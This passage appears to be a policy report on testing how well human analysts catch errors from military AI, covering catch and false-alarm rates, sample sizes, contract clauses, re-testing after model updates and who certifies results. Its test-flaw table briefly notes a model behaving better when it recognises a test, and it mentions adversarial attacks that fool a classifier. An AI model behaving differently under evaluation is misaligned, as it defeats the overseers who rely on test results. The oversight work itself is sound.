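The clock starts when the system produces the faulty output, so the time taken to notice the fault includes time in the analyst's queue. It stops when the correction takes effect, for instance when the planners receive the withdrawal, rather than when the analyst clicks a button. Testers who time only the analyst's work on a flag can easily miss the delays that matter most.

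The deadline should match the fastest case the certificate will cover. If planners usually fix their target list after an hour but sometimes after 20 minutes, the limit is 20 minutes. The alternative is to exclude the fast cases from the certificate and forbid using the system for them.

Average times can hide failures. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes and corrections take 15 on average, but one in five exceeds the limit. A team that notices every fault then has a catch rate of only 80 per cent, because a late correction counts as a miss. Testers should also record the time for each step, because long waits in the queue require more analysts or fewer flags, while slow diagnosis requires better information.

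Some deadlines are too short for any operator to check the system's output. A Patriot operator with less than ten seconds to judge an aircraft, for example, has little chance of investigating why the system misclassified it. In such cases, the buyer can require approval before the system acts, restrict where it operates, or stop calling the arrangement supervision.

### Why the test needs two limits

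Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. Operators have a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

50 × 0.90 = 45 faults caught and 5 missed

9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498 correct outputs wrongly overridden

Operators override about 543 outputs to catch those 45 faults, so only one override in 12 is right despite the good catch rate. At two minutes per override, a second analyst would need 18 hours to review them all. Planners who keep finding that a withdrawn flag was correct may also start to ignore withdrawals. The buyer should therefore set the minimum catch rate from the number of missed faults that commanders can accept, and the maximum false-alarm rate from the number of wrong overrides that the unit can handle.

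Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well operators tell faulty outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ is about 2.9. A d′ of zero means that operators reject faulty and correct outputs at the same rate, which is no better than guessing.

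A second team that catches 80 per cent of faults with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent also has a d′ of about 2.9. It misses ten faults instead of five, but overrides only 199 correct outputs instead of 498. The teams are equally good at telling faults from correct outputs, but the second wants more evidence before overriding the machine. Clearer instructions about when to withdraw a flag might be enough to fix that.

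A third team, with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, has a d′ of only about 1.7. If it became suspicious enough to reach a 90 per cent catch rate, it would also override about a third of correct outputs. This team needs better pictures, more training or a different task.

The measure d′ is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't be the pass mark, because teams with the same value can miss very different numbers of faults. It also assumes that the evidence for faulty and correct outputs follows two normal curves of equal spread, which is doubtful if some faults are obvious and others almost invisible.

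### Choosing the faults

Real past errors are the natural starting point because nobody can call them unrealistic. The supplier's test records and any service records probably contain some. Service records leave out errors that nobody noticed, so testers should also recheck old outputs and add some of the errors they find.

Novel errors show how operators cope with something their training didn't cover. Ordinary test designs seldom find these errors, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), because they cover only selected conditions and rely on performance changing smoothly in between. A tiny change in a machine-learning model's input can sharply change its output, so these tests tend to overestimate how predictable the system is and miss its worst behaviour. The guidebook recommends searching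 for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next. For the classifier, a program could vary the snow, shadows and camera angle in simulated pictures until the classifier mislabels a tanker as a missile truck. Testers could then show analysts the resulting false flags.

Attacks are a separate category because an enemy chooses them to fool both the machine and the person. Someone might paint a pattern on a bus to make the classifier flag it as a missile truck, or tamper with the pictures used for training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires survivability testing to include such attacks. A buyer should also find out whether analysts notice when an attack has fooled the classifier.

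If the buyer has promised that analysts will catch what the classifier misses, testers also need pictures of real missile trucks that are shown to analysts without a flag. Whatever categories of fault they use, testers should draw the faults at random from a large pool, because a tester who picks them by hand will tend to choose memorable ones.

Testers need the right answer for every output, including those they believe are correct. Otherwise, they will record a false alarm when an analyst catches an error they missed. Independent experts can supply the answers from later pictures or other sensors, without seeing the classifier's labels.

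### How many faults and how many operators

If a team's true catch rate were exactly 90 per cent, its chance of catching 29 independent faults in a row would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

A team that catches all 29 has therefore shown a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Allowing a miss requires a larger test:

| Catch rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Faults with no misses | Faults with one miss |
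|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Small tests often fail good teams. A team with a true catch rate of 95 per cent would pass the 29-fault test only 23 per cent of the time and the 46-fault test 32 per cent of the time. At a catch rate of 98 per cent, those chances rise to 56 and 77 per cent. A supplier can reasonably ask for a larger test with more misses allowed, so long as both sides agree on both numbers beforehand.

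Lower thresholds don't necessarily make the test smaller. Because people missed so many plausible errors in experiments, a buyer might require a team to catch only 60 per cent of faults in a low-risk task. The test would still need roughly 150 independent faults to give a team that really catches 70 per cent a four-in-five chance of showing that it meets the threshold.

All these figures assume independent trials, but one careful analyst may catch every fault while a tired one misses several. Testers can correct for this with the correlation between one person's results, ρ, and the number of faults each person sees, m:

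independent trials ≈ total faults ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ten operators, six faults each and a correlation of 0.2:

60 ÷ [1 + (5 × 0.2)] = 30

The 60 faults are equivalent to about 30 independent trials, which is just enough to demonstrate 90 per cent, but only if nobody misses a fault. Giving each of the ten operators 12 faults raises the equivalent to only about 38 trials. At this correlation, ten operators can't provide more than 50 independent trials, however many faults they see. Twenty operators with six faults each provide 60.

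Demonstrating 99 per cent takes about 100 operators, each tested on six faults, with no misses. Few programmes could find that many analysts, so a buyer should be very sceptical of a 99 per cent claim based on a small trial. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption. Testers should estimate it in a pilot study, because a final test without misses provides no information about it.

The faults need to vary too. If all ten operators see the same six faults, the test measures only how well they catch those six. Requiring a 90 per cent catch rate separately for past errors, novel errors and attacks would take about 18 operators, each given two different faults of each kind. The 36 faults in each category would be equivalent to 30 independent trials, and the operators could again miss none.

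The same problem is greater for false alarms. Ten operators might judge 12,000 correct outputs between them, but even a correlation of 0.05 among each operator's judgements would make those outputs only as informative as about 200 independent trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the team would need to observe a rate of about 2 per cent or lower.

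### Making the session realistic

*Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, recommends matching "the context of test to context of use". It suggests field exercises, wargames and software that records operators' actions without interrupting them. For the classifier, matching the context means having representative users work at their own stations with their usual records, sensors and colleagues.

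Fault frequency is the hardest condition to reproduce. In the example of 10,000 outputs, one in 200 is faulty, so an analyst has to judge 1,200 outputs to see six faults. At ten seconds each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes, which fits into a shift alongside other duties. If only one output in 10,000 were faulty, seeing six faults would take 60,000 outputs and about 167 hours per analyst. Testers would have to make faults more common in the test. Because this tends to raise the catch rate, they should record the fault frequency next to the result.

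The system's own mistakes count towards that frequency. If 50 of the 10,000 outputs are already wrong and testers add 50 more, the frequency doubles. Testers can avoid this by using recorded outputs and replacing the original faults with seeded ones. The number of seeded faults should vary between operators, so that nobody learns how many to expect and stops looking after finding that many.

The workload should match the busiest conditions the certificate will cover, including phone calls, urgent requests and shift handovers. Testers should spread the faults randomly over the whole shift, including the last hours, and run some sessions at night if analysts work then. Tired people judge their own accuracy poorly, as in the sonar experiment, so testers shouldn't let participants decide when they are too tired to continue.

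### A comparison without the AI

Testers should also have analysts search the raw pictures without the classifier, because a good catch rate doesn't show that the system is worth having. Half the analysts can use the classifier in the first round and half in the second, with different pictures of similar difficulty in each round, so that practice doesn't favour either method. Running the classifier alone on the same pictures shows how much the analysts add.

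The catch rate can't be calculated without the AI, so comparing analysts with and without it has to use the results of the whole job. Suppose the pictures contain 100 real missile trucks. Without the classifier, analysts find 60 and report three vehicles that aren't missile trucks. With it, they find 90 but report eight false ones. Commanders have to decide whether finding 30 more trucks justifies five more false targets.

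The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook also recommends human performance as a baseline for autonomous systems, though it warns that relevant standards may not exist, and tools for applying them are still in development. A buyer will often have to measure the baseline from scratch. The buyer should measure it with analysts who still regularly search by hand. Analysts who have relied on the classifier for a year may have lost some skill, and testing them would then set the baseline too low and make the AI look more useful than it is.

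### What questionnaires can and can't add

Trust and workload questionnaires are cheap and can help explain a result. The NASA Task Load Index, for example, asks people to rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. If two teams have the same catch rate but one reports far more strain, that team will probably struggle first when more flags arrive. Trust ratings are most useful alongside performance data. When operators report high trust and miss many faults, that suggests automation bias. Many false alarms from operators who report low trust suggests that they reject too much.

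None of this can replace measured performance, because people can miss a fault and still feel confident, as happened in the coding experiment. A team that accepts every flag without checking it could report a light workload and complete trust.

ARLIS's report lists three questions about an AI tool: whether it is useful, whether it is usable, and whether people use it appropriately. Operators' opinions are good evidence on the first two. Appropriate use includes relying on the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To find out whether operators do this, testers have to compare the operators' decisions with the correct answers.

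Questions about situation awareness come closer to measuring performance because they have right answers. Testers might pause the exercise, blank the screen and ask what the classifier has just flagged, why it matters and what is likely to happen next. A wrong answer can reveal a misunderstanding that a lucky decision would hide. But the pause may make operators more alert, so these questions belong in a separate session. For the same reason, testers should leave questionnaires until the end.

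### What Pentagon guidance requires

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, comes closer to a test of supervision than the department's instructions on testing and HSI. Operational testers must evaluate whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" to prevent unintended outcomes. They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The required evaluation also covers usability, response time, users' confidence and the quality of instructions.

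The manual sets no minimum catch rate, number of trials or fault frequency. Its workload measure is how much work the system can handle, so a buyer should specify operator workload separately. The manual requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs. Buyers should keep seeded faults just as secret. An erroneous input isn't enough to test supervision, because the system may handle it correctly and leave the operator with nothing to catch.

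The larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (a method that trains a model through rewards) until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the classifier but not the chatbot that summarises the classifier's flags. Yet the department's AI uses that GAO examined in 2026 included agentic AI. A buyer can still apply the manual's list of operator evaluations to such a system by agreement.

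The two guidebooks cover developmental testing and are advisory. The autonomy guidebook bases the test on the person's role. If a human must approve each action, it recommends testing whether the interface supports informed decisions. If a human monitors the system and can step in, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and raises alerts, and whether the human responds well. An assessor who ran only these tests would miss confident errors that raise no alert. The guidebook also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so it probably doesn't cover the classifier.

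The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that measures for human-machine teams are still evolving. It recommends checking whether a team made its decision for valid reasons, because a good outcome in one test may not carry over to other conditions. For example, an analyst who withdraws a false flag only to shorten the queue would also withdraw a correct one. The website of the Pentagon's AI office, ai.mil, also lists a framework for human-systems integration (HSI) testing of AI.

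These rules may soon change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its policies on weapon testing and systems engineering by the end of the year. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require agreements on continuing user feedback in its test plans, and planned only to advise programme managers to invite fleet representatives to join their test planning teams. A buyer should check which edition is in force before citing this guidance.

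### How the test can mislead

| Flaw in the test | How it makes supervision look | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are more common than in service | Better | Operators expect errors and look harder |
| Operators know that the test is about catching errors | Better | They check outputs they would normally accept |
| Only volunteers or the best analysts take part | Better | Weaker users will also operate the system |
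| Training included the same faults | Better | Operators remember the answers |
| Testers drop "unfair" faults afterwards | Better | The hardest faults disappear |
| The team retakes the test until it passes | Better | Three attempts at the 29-fault test raise a 90 per cent team's chance of passing from about 5 to 13 per cent |
| The model behaves better because it recognises a test | Better | Operators face fewer of its real errors |
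| Testers treat repeated trials as independent | More certain than it is | The sample is smaller than it appears |
| Mistakes have no consequences | Worse | Operators have less reason to be careful |
| Other sensors or records are missing | Worse | Operators lack evidence they would have at work |
| Operators are new to the display | Worse | Some errors come from unfamiliar controls |
| The answer key is wrong | Better or worse | Testers may miscount both catches and false alarms |

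Most of these flaws make operators look better than they are. Careful design can remove many of the flaws, but two are hard to avoid. Operators usually know they are in a trial, which makes them more alert, and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which may make them less careful. These effects may not cancel out. Evaluators can partly check for them by comparing how long analysts spend on each flag in the trial and at work. If analysts take 12 seconds in the trial and 4 at work, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

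## Writing the requirement into the contract and re-testing after model updates

A test result gives the buyer leverage over the supplier only if payment for the system depends on it. The contract also has to cover future versions of the model, because the supplier may replace the tested one within weeks.

The chatbot that summarises the drone-image classifier's flags is the kind of commercial model that the Pentagon wants to field within 30 days of release. Suppose an analyst checks each summary before it goes to the staff who plan the next day's flights, and any mistake the analyst misses leads to a wasted flight.

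### A weak clause and a measurable one

Both of these clauses are invented illustrations. The first is weak:

> A human will remain in the loop for all decisions that the system supports.

A supplier could satisfy this with an analyst who approves every summary unread. A measurable version might be:

> The buyer will accept version 4.2 of the chatbot (its weights, instructions, tools and connected data) only after the following test. Fifty analysts, drawn at random from the units that will use the chatbot, will each check 72 summaries at 12 an hour, with a third of the analysts working at night. Six of each analyst's summaries will contain a seeded fault. Together, the analysts must correct at least 202 of the 300 faults, each within 20 minutes after the summary appears, and wrongly reject no more than 264 of the 3,300 correct summaries. If they fail to meet either requirement, the buyer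 may refuse version 4.2, withhold payment for it and keep using the last accepted version at the same price.

The buyer here wants 95 per cent confidence that analysts catch at least 60 per cent of faults. The pass mark is 67 per cent because a weaker team could score 60 on the test by luck. For the same reason, the clause allows at most 8 per cent false alarms in the test, to show that the true rate is below 10 per cent.

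A supplier can fairly refuse to guarantee the performance of analysts who work for someone else, so the illustration makes the result a condition of acceptance, and the supplier owes no damages for failure. The supplier should be able to see the test rules beforehand and the results afterwards. Otherwise, a buyer who regretted the purchase could get out of it by testing untrained analysts.

### What auditors found in 13 purchases

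In its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements. Officials at all four agencies reported difficulty with both testing and contract terms. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the findings can't show how common each problem is.

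The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They wrote performance requirements into later contracts and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after award. A buyer who orders the chatbot through an existing contract may likewise be unable to add the measurable requirement.

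Suppliers sometimes add AI that nobody specified. GSA, for example, bought maintenance-tracking software, and the supplier added a customer-service chatbot. The buyer then has no agreed standard to test the AI against.

The agencies also lost much of what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial pictures was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA continued with the same supplier for another 12 months. A later assessor could have drawn seeded faults from such a record. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, and documented no lessons even though it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect such lessons, and all four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change that.

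GAO's findings on testing concern the performance of models, so they leave open how often the people using those models caught errors.

### What federal buying rules provide

According to GAO, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies to include contract terms on testing, privacy and risk management, and encourages them to test products before award. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the supplier can't see and that resemble the data the system will process in service. This approach would suit a test with seeded faults. But the memorandum exempts national security systems, so a defence buyer may have to adopt its terms voluntarily.

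GSA's new clause for large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is more specific. Alston Privacy's account of a draft says the clause is meant for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue from which agencies order at agreed prices. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would therefore apply to the chatbot, if the buyer used a GSA contract, but not to the classifier. The clause also overrides conflicting supplier terms, including click-through licences.

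Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time. The right to suspend is a strong remedy, but a trial with 50 analysts is not an automated assessment, so a buyer who wants such a trial should secure separate access for it.

Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate, more biased or less safe. The period starts when the supplier identifies the change, so analysts may already be using the altered model when the notice arrives. Suppliers do not seem to have to report improvements, although an update that removes only the easy errors can lower the share of errors that analysts catch.

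According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause requires a supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to offer a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. If another company decides when the old model is retired, the supplier only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

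GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported that an early draft of the GSA clause required AI systems to support human oversight, intervention and traceability. According to Zava, the final clause requires a summary of the system's intermediate actions and retrieval sources, as far as the system records them. This summary could help an analyst trace a false sentence to its source, but it doesn't show whether analysts notice false sentences.

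A newer Pentagon software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that defence organisations must verify an AI capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them in operation. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. As Harper describes it, the review rule has the same weakness as the first illustration, because it doesn't specify what share of bad changes the reviewer must catch.

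### What to secure before award

A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. The contract for the chatbot should settle five things:

- Access for testing. The supplier provides the exact version that analysts will use, by a fixed date, for trials with people as well as automated benchmarks.
- Operator logs. The buyer owns records of when each summary appeared, when the analyst opened it, what the analyst decided and when any correction took effect. Without these times, nobody can enforce the 20-minute limit.
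- Notice of model changes. The supplier announces every change before it takes effect, including improvements and changes to the model's built-in instructions.
- The right to refuse or reverse an update. The supplier keeps the last accepted version running for an agreed period and restores it within a day on request.
- Money for user trials. The budget has its own line for analysts' time, test stations and the experts who write the answer key. The contract should also fix the price of licences for testing, since AI licences can be expensive. The Army told GAO that it had rejected an offer of about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting AI.

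The right to refuse an update lasts only as long as someone runs the old model. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that builds on such a model can't promise to keep it for two years. The unit therefore needs a way to work without the chatbot, such as having analysts write the summaries themselves.

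### Readiness levels on the software acquisition pathway

Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't reflect how AI works. The software acquisition pathway, which DoD Instruction 5000.87 set out in 2020, suits AI better. It has planning and execution phases, and programmes must deliver new capability at least once a year, though many release software far more often. Programmes on the pathway don't count as major defence acquisition programmes, whatever they cost, so a buyer probably can't rely on the law that delays full production of major weapons until operational testing is complete.

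HRL 1 to 3 fit the planning phase, when the programme writes down its users' needs. HRL 4 to 6 fit the work up to the minimum viable product, an early version that users try and comment on. The programme should reach HRL 7 and 8 before the first release ready for operational use, and HRL 9 once units use it.

HRL 8 fits this pathway least well because it leads to approval for full production, and a programme on this pathway has no single production decision. The decision to release each version has to take its place. A release that changes the model should lose its HRL 9 rating until the programme has checked the new version with operators. The pathway also requires a user agreement, in which the operators' organisation commits people to the project. That agreement is a good place to reserve analysts for future tests, since a programme that waits for an update before looking for 50 of them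 has already lost most of its time.

### Three grades of model update

To grade an update, the buyer should run the same inputs through the new version and the last version that passed a full test, then compare the errors. If the buyer compares each update only with the one before, ten small changes could add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

Counting the errors isn't enough, because some kinds are harder to catch than others. The buyer can estimate the new catch rate by taking the rate for each kind from the last full test and weighting it by how common that kind is now:

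expected catch rate = sum of (new share of each kind of error × its old catch rate)

Suppose analysts caught 85 per cent of wrong vehicle counts and 55 per cent of invented details, and the two were equally common. Their overall rate was 70 per cent. After an update, only 20 per cent of errors are wrong counts:

(0.20 × 85%) + (0.80 × 55%) = 61%

This estimate assumes that the new version's invented details are as easy to spot as the old version's, so a buyer can use it to choose a test but not as a substitute for testing.

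| Test after the update | Evidence | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| No test | The outputs match on the comparison set, and the display, tasks, users and permissions are unchanged | None |
| Short regression test | Some outputs differ, but reviewers find no new kind of error and the expected catch rate falls by no more than five percentage points | 12 |
| Full test | Reviewers find a new kind of error, the expected catch rate falls further, or the display, tasks, users or permissions have changed | 50 |

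If the supplier won't provide the evidence, the update should get a full test. This gives suppliers a reason to cooperate.

An update that only moves the classifier to new hardware could easily qualify to skip the test. If 3,000 labels all match those from before the move, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one label in 1,000 has changed. A chatbot's wording often varies between runs, so reviewers have to compare the facts in its summaries, and few of its updates will qualify to skip the test.

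In the short test, 12 analysts each see six faults, and the team must catch at least 44 of the 72 to pass. A team that fails takes a full test. If each analyst's results are as correlated with one another as the full test assumes, a team that still catches 70 per cent of faults would pass about nine times in ten, and a team that has dropped to 50 per cent would fail about nine times in ten. The short test can detect a large drop in the catch rate but can't reliably distinguish 65 per cent from 60.

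### A worked example with a 30-day deadline

A supplier releases a new model for the chatbot on a Monday and gives the buyer access the same day. The buyer has ten test stations, and each analyst needs one for a day.

| Stage | Short test, working days | Full test, working days |
|---|---|---|
| Run both versions on the comparison set | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Sort the errors and grade the update | 4–6 | 4–6 |
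| Prepare the faults and the answer key | 7 | 7–12 |
| Test the analysts | 8–9 | 13–17 |
| Score the results and decide | 10 | 18–20 |

Reviewers find that the new model counts vehicles more accurately but sometimes merges two convoys into one. The old model never made this error, so the update needs a full test with 50 analysts. The test takes 20 working days, which leaves two days before the deadline. If the supplier had granted access three days late, the buyer would miss the deadline. If the reviewers had found no new kind of error, 12 analysts could have finished the short test within two weeks.

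These time estimates assume that the buyer already has the stations, a pool of past errors and analysts on call. A buyer who starts without them could easily need three months.

### Monitoring in service

Suppose the chatbot writes 2,000 summaries a month, 100 of them faulty, and analysts do as well as they did in the test. They would catch 70 of the faulty summaries and wrongly reject 152 correct ones, so they would override about 11 per cent of all summaries.

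If the override rate later falls to 5 per cent, the chatbot may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped reading the summaries. Experts can find out which by rechecking a random sample of accepted summaries against the original flags and later pictures. In this example, analysts accept 1,778 summaries a month, 30 of them faulty. A sample of 300 would contain about five faulty ones, too few for a firm estimate, so the buyer should combine three months' samples. Experts also need to recheck the rejected summaries to see which were actually faulty.

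The contract should state in advance when the certificate lapses. For the chatbot, it could lapse in any of these cases:

- The supplier changes the model and nobody has graded the update.
- The unit uses the chatbot for tasks or under conditions that the certificate doesn't cover.
- Experts find more than 36 faults among 900 accepted summaries (4 per cent).
- The estimated catch rate over three months falls below 50 per cent.

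An estimate between 50 and 60 per cent, or an alarm about drift in the inputs, would trigger a short test within two weeks, and the certificate would lapse if nobody ran the test. The limit on missed faults covers drift that leaves the catch rate unchanged. If the number of faulty summaries tripled and analysts still caught 70 per cent, the experts would expect about 49 faults in their 900 summaries, well above the limit.

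When a certificate lapses, the unit goes back to the last accepted version or to writing summaries by hand. If neither is possible, commanders will face strong pressure to ignore the lapse, so the buyer should test the fallback before fielding the chatbot.

### Whether re-testing is worth the delay

Re-testing can keep a better model from its users. Suppose an update cuts the chatbot's faulty summaries from 100 a month to 40, but the remaining faults are harder to spot and the catch rate drops from 70 per cent to 55. Analysts would then miss 18 faults a month instead of 30. A buyer who applied the 60 per cent threshold rigidly would spend four weeks re-testing and then reject the safer version.

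The contract should therefore let the buyer accept an update that fails on catch rate if fewer faults get through and none of the serious kinds becomes more common. The buyer would then replace the certificate with one that states the new rate. The buyer still needs the test to know whether the update is safer, because the supplier's accuracy figures would be the same however many faults the analysts caught. If analysts caught fewer than 25 per cent of the 40 remaining faults, more than 30 would get through each month and the better model would have made matters worse.

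The cost is moderate for a large organisation. With monthly updates, of which three a year need a full test and nine a short one, analysts would spend 258 days a year on testing:

(3 × 50) + (9 × 12) = 258

That is a little more than one full-time post, or about 0.6 per cent of the working time of 200 analysts. The experts and test stations would cost extra. Operator tests need not extend the schedule by their full length, because they can run while security staff authorise the software, a process that has routinely taken the services three months or more.

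A unit with 20 analysts can't run the full test. It could borrow analysts from other units, accept a less certain result or adopt only one update in three. Any of these might be acceptable for a chatbot that plans reconnaissance flights. If the unit began using the same chatbot to rank targets for a strike, it should keep the old version until it could find enough analysts to test the new one.

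## Deciding who may issue the certificate

After the 50 analysts finish checking the chatbot's summaries, someone has to decide whether the analysts passed, sign the certificate, and withdraw it if it lapses. The signer needs the expertise to judge a test of human performance, enough independence to report a failure, access to the raw results, and the power to keep a failed system out of service. No Pentagon office clearly meets all four requirements.

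### Who could sign

The supplier knows its model best. Its engineers can see the training data and past errors, so they may know of weaknesses that nobody else would think to test. They usually know much less about how analysts work, and their company loses money if the analysts fail. For major weapons, the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* already bars a contractor's employees from running operational tests of a system they worked on. Companies that helped develop or build the system generally need a written waiver to advise on those tests. A buyer could put the same rule in a contract for something as small as the drone-image classifier.

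The programme office has the most practical power, because it can refuse delivery, withhold payment and require access to the model in the contract. But its managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and under DoD Instruction 5000.95 they also plan the human-factors work, so they would be certifying their own project.

The service's human-factors specialists are the best people to design the test and interpret the results. Their independence depends on who employs them, and they can advise against fielding a system but can't prevent it. They assessed the Patriot for two decades without anyone having tested whether its operators could catch its errors.

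The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the department, has the strongest legal position. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals that included test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Under the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The section also lets the Director give views directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval, access the department's records, and send observers to any operational test.

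Even so, the Director can't veto a system. The law that delays full production of major weapons, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, requires only that initial operational testing "is completed", and a system can complete the testing but perform badly. The Director can then only report the result and leave others to act on it, as Congress did when it withheld most of the money for new IVAS headsets. The department can also deploy a capability before testing is complete. The Director may then use records from the field to complete the testing, but the U.S. Code lets the defence secretary decide when and how to provide them.

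The Director might never review a small software programme like the classifier. The services have their own operational test agencies, which report to service leaders rather than programme offices. They have trained evaluators and can get soldiers to take part in tests. Their weakness is that others can ignore them, as happened to the Army evaluators who criticised the upgraded Patriot in 2006.

An outside body, such as a national laboratory or a non-profit research institute, has no stake in the programme, but it depends on the department for security clearances, data and money. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the department's raw test data, lost its role supporting the Director in May 2025. The Director's staff then had no access to that data for about two months, according to GAO.

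| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power to stop fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Strong on the model, weak on operators' work | None | Full access to the model, little to operators | Can decline to deliver |
| Programme office | Broad | Low | Whatever the contract secures | High, through delivery and payment |
| Human-factors staff | Strong on operators | Depends on their employer | Depends on the programme | None |
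| Service test agency | Strong on realistic testing, less certain on AI | Fairly high | Good for operators; the contract decides for the model | Little |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Strong, but thinner since 2025 | High | The department's records | Can hold up full production of major weapons until testing is complete |
| Outside body | Varies | High, until its contract comes up for renewal | Whatever the department allows | None, unless a law or contract provides it |

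### What the AI oversight office can handle

GAO's October 2026 review covers how the department approaches what it calls responsible AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress department-wide oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each.

Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, which suggests that committees are easier to create than requirements. Six had identified operational risks, and four said they had identified none. An assessor should probably worry more about those four, since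 it is hard to believe that a military AI project has no such risks.

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. Some were also at an early stage, and the survey ran in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy made speed the priority. The tenets also don't test supervision, since a project could satisfy them all without anyone counting how many errors its operators catch.

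The Responsible AI Division, which would have to help, is very small. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023 but had filled three by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called this "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility. The department had reported 378 projects, so each of the three people would have 126 even if the division did nothing else.

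A council meant to resolve problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither. It also has trouble counting the people it could draw on. As of September 2025, an older GAO recommendation that it set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce was still open.

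Letting the AI office sign certificates would also create a conflict of interest, because the office reports to the official who can excuse a programme from needing one. It used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but GAO notes that the department moved it to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. That official also develops HSI policy and runs the board that can waive testing requirements.

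### The cuts to the operational test office

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

According to GAO, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives a higher starting figure of 94 employees, and a critical letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes a GAO briefing that puts the earlier total at 126. All three sources report that 30 civilian posts remained after the cuts.

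The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the cuts, it had about three programmes for each authorised civilian post:

265 ÷ 89 ≈ 3.0

173 ÷ 45 ≈ 3.8

The load per post was therefore more than a quarter higher in January 2026, even though the office had dropped a third of its programmes. (These figures exclude military staff.) The recovery was also uneven. The cyber assessment team had nine of its former ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its former 19. GAO's breakdown shows no team devoted to AI.

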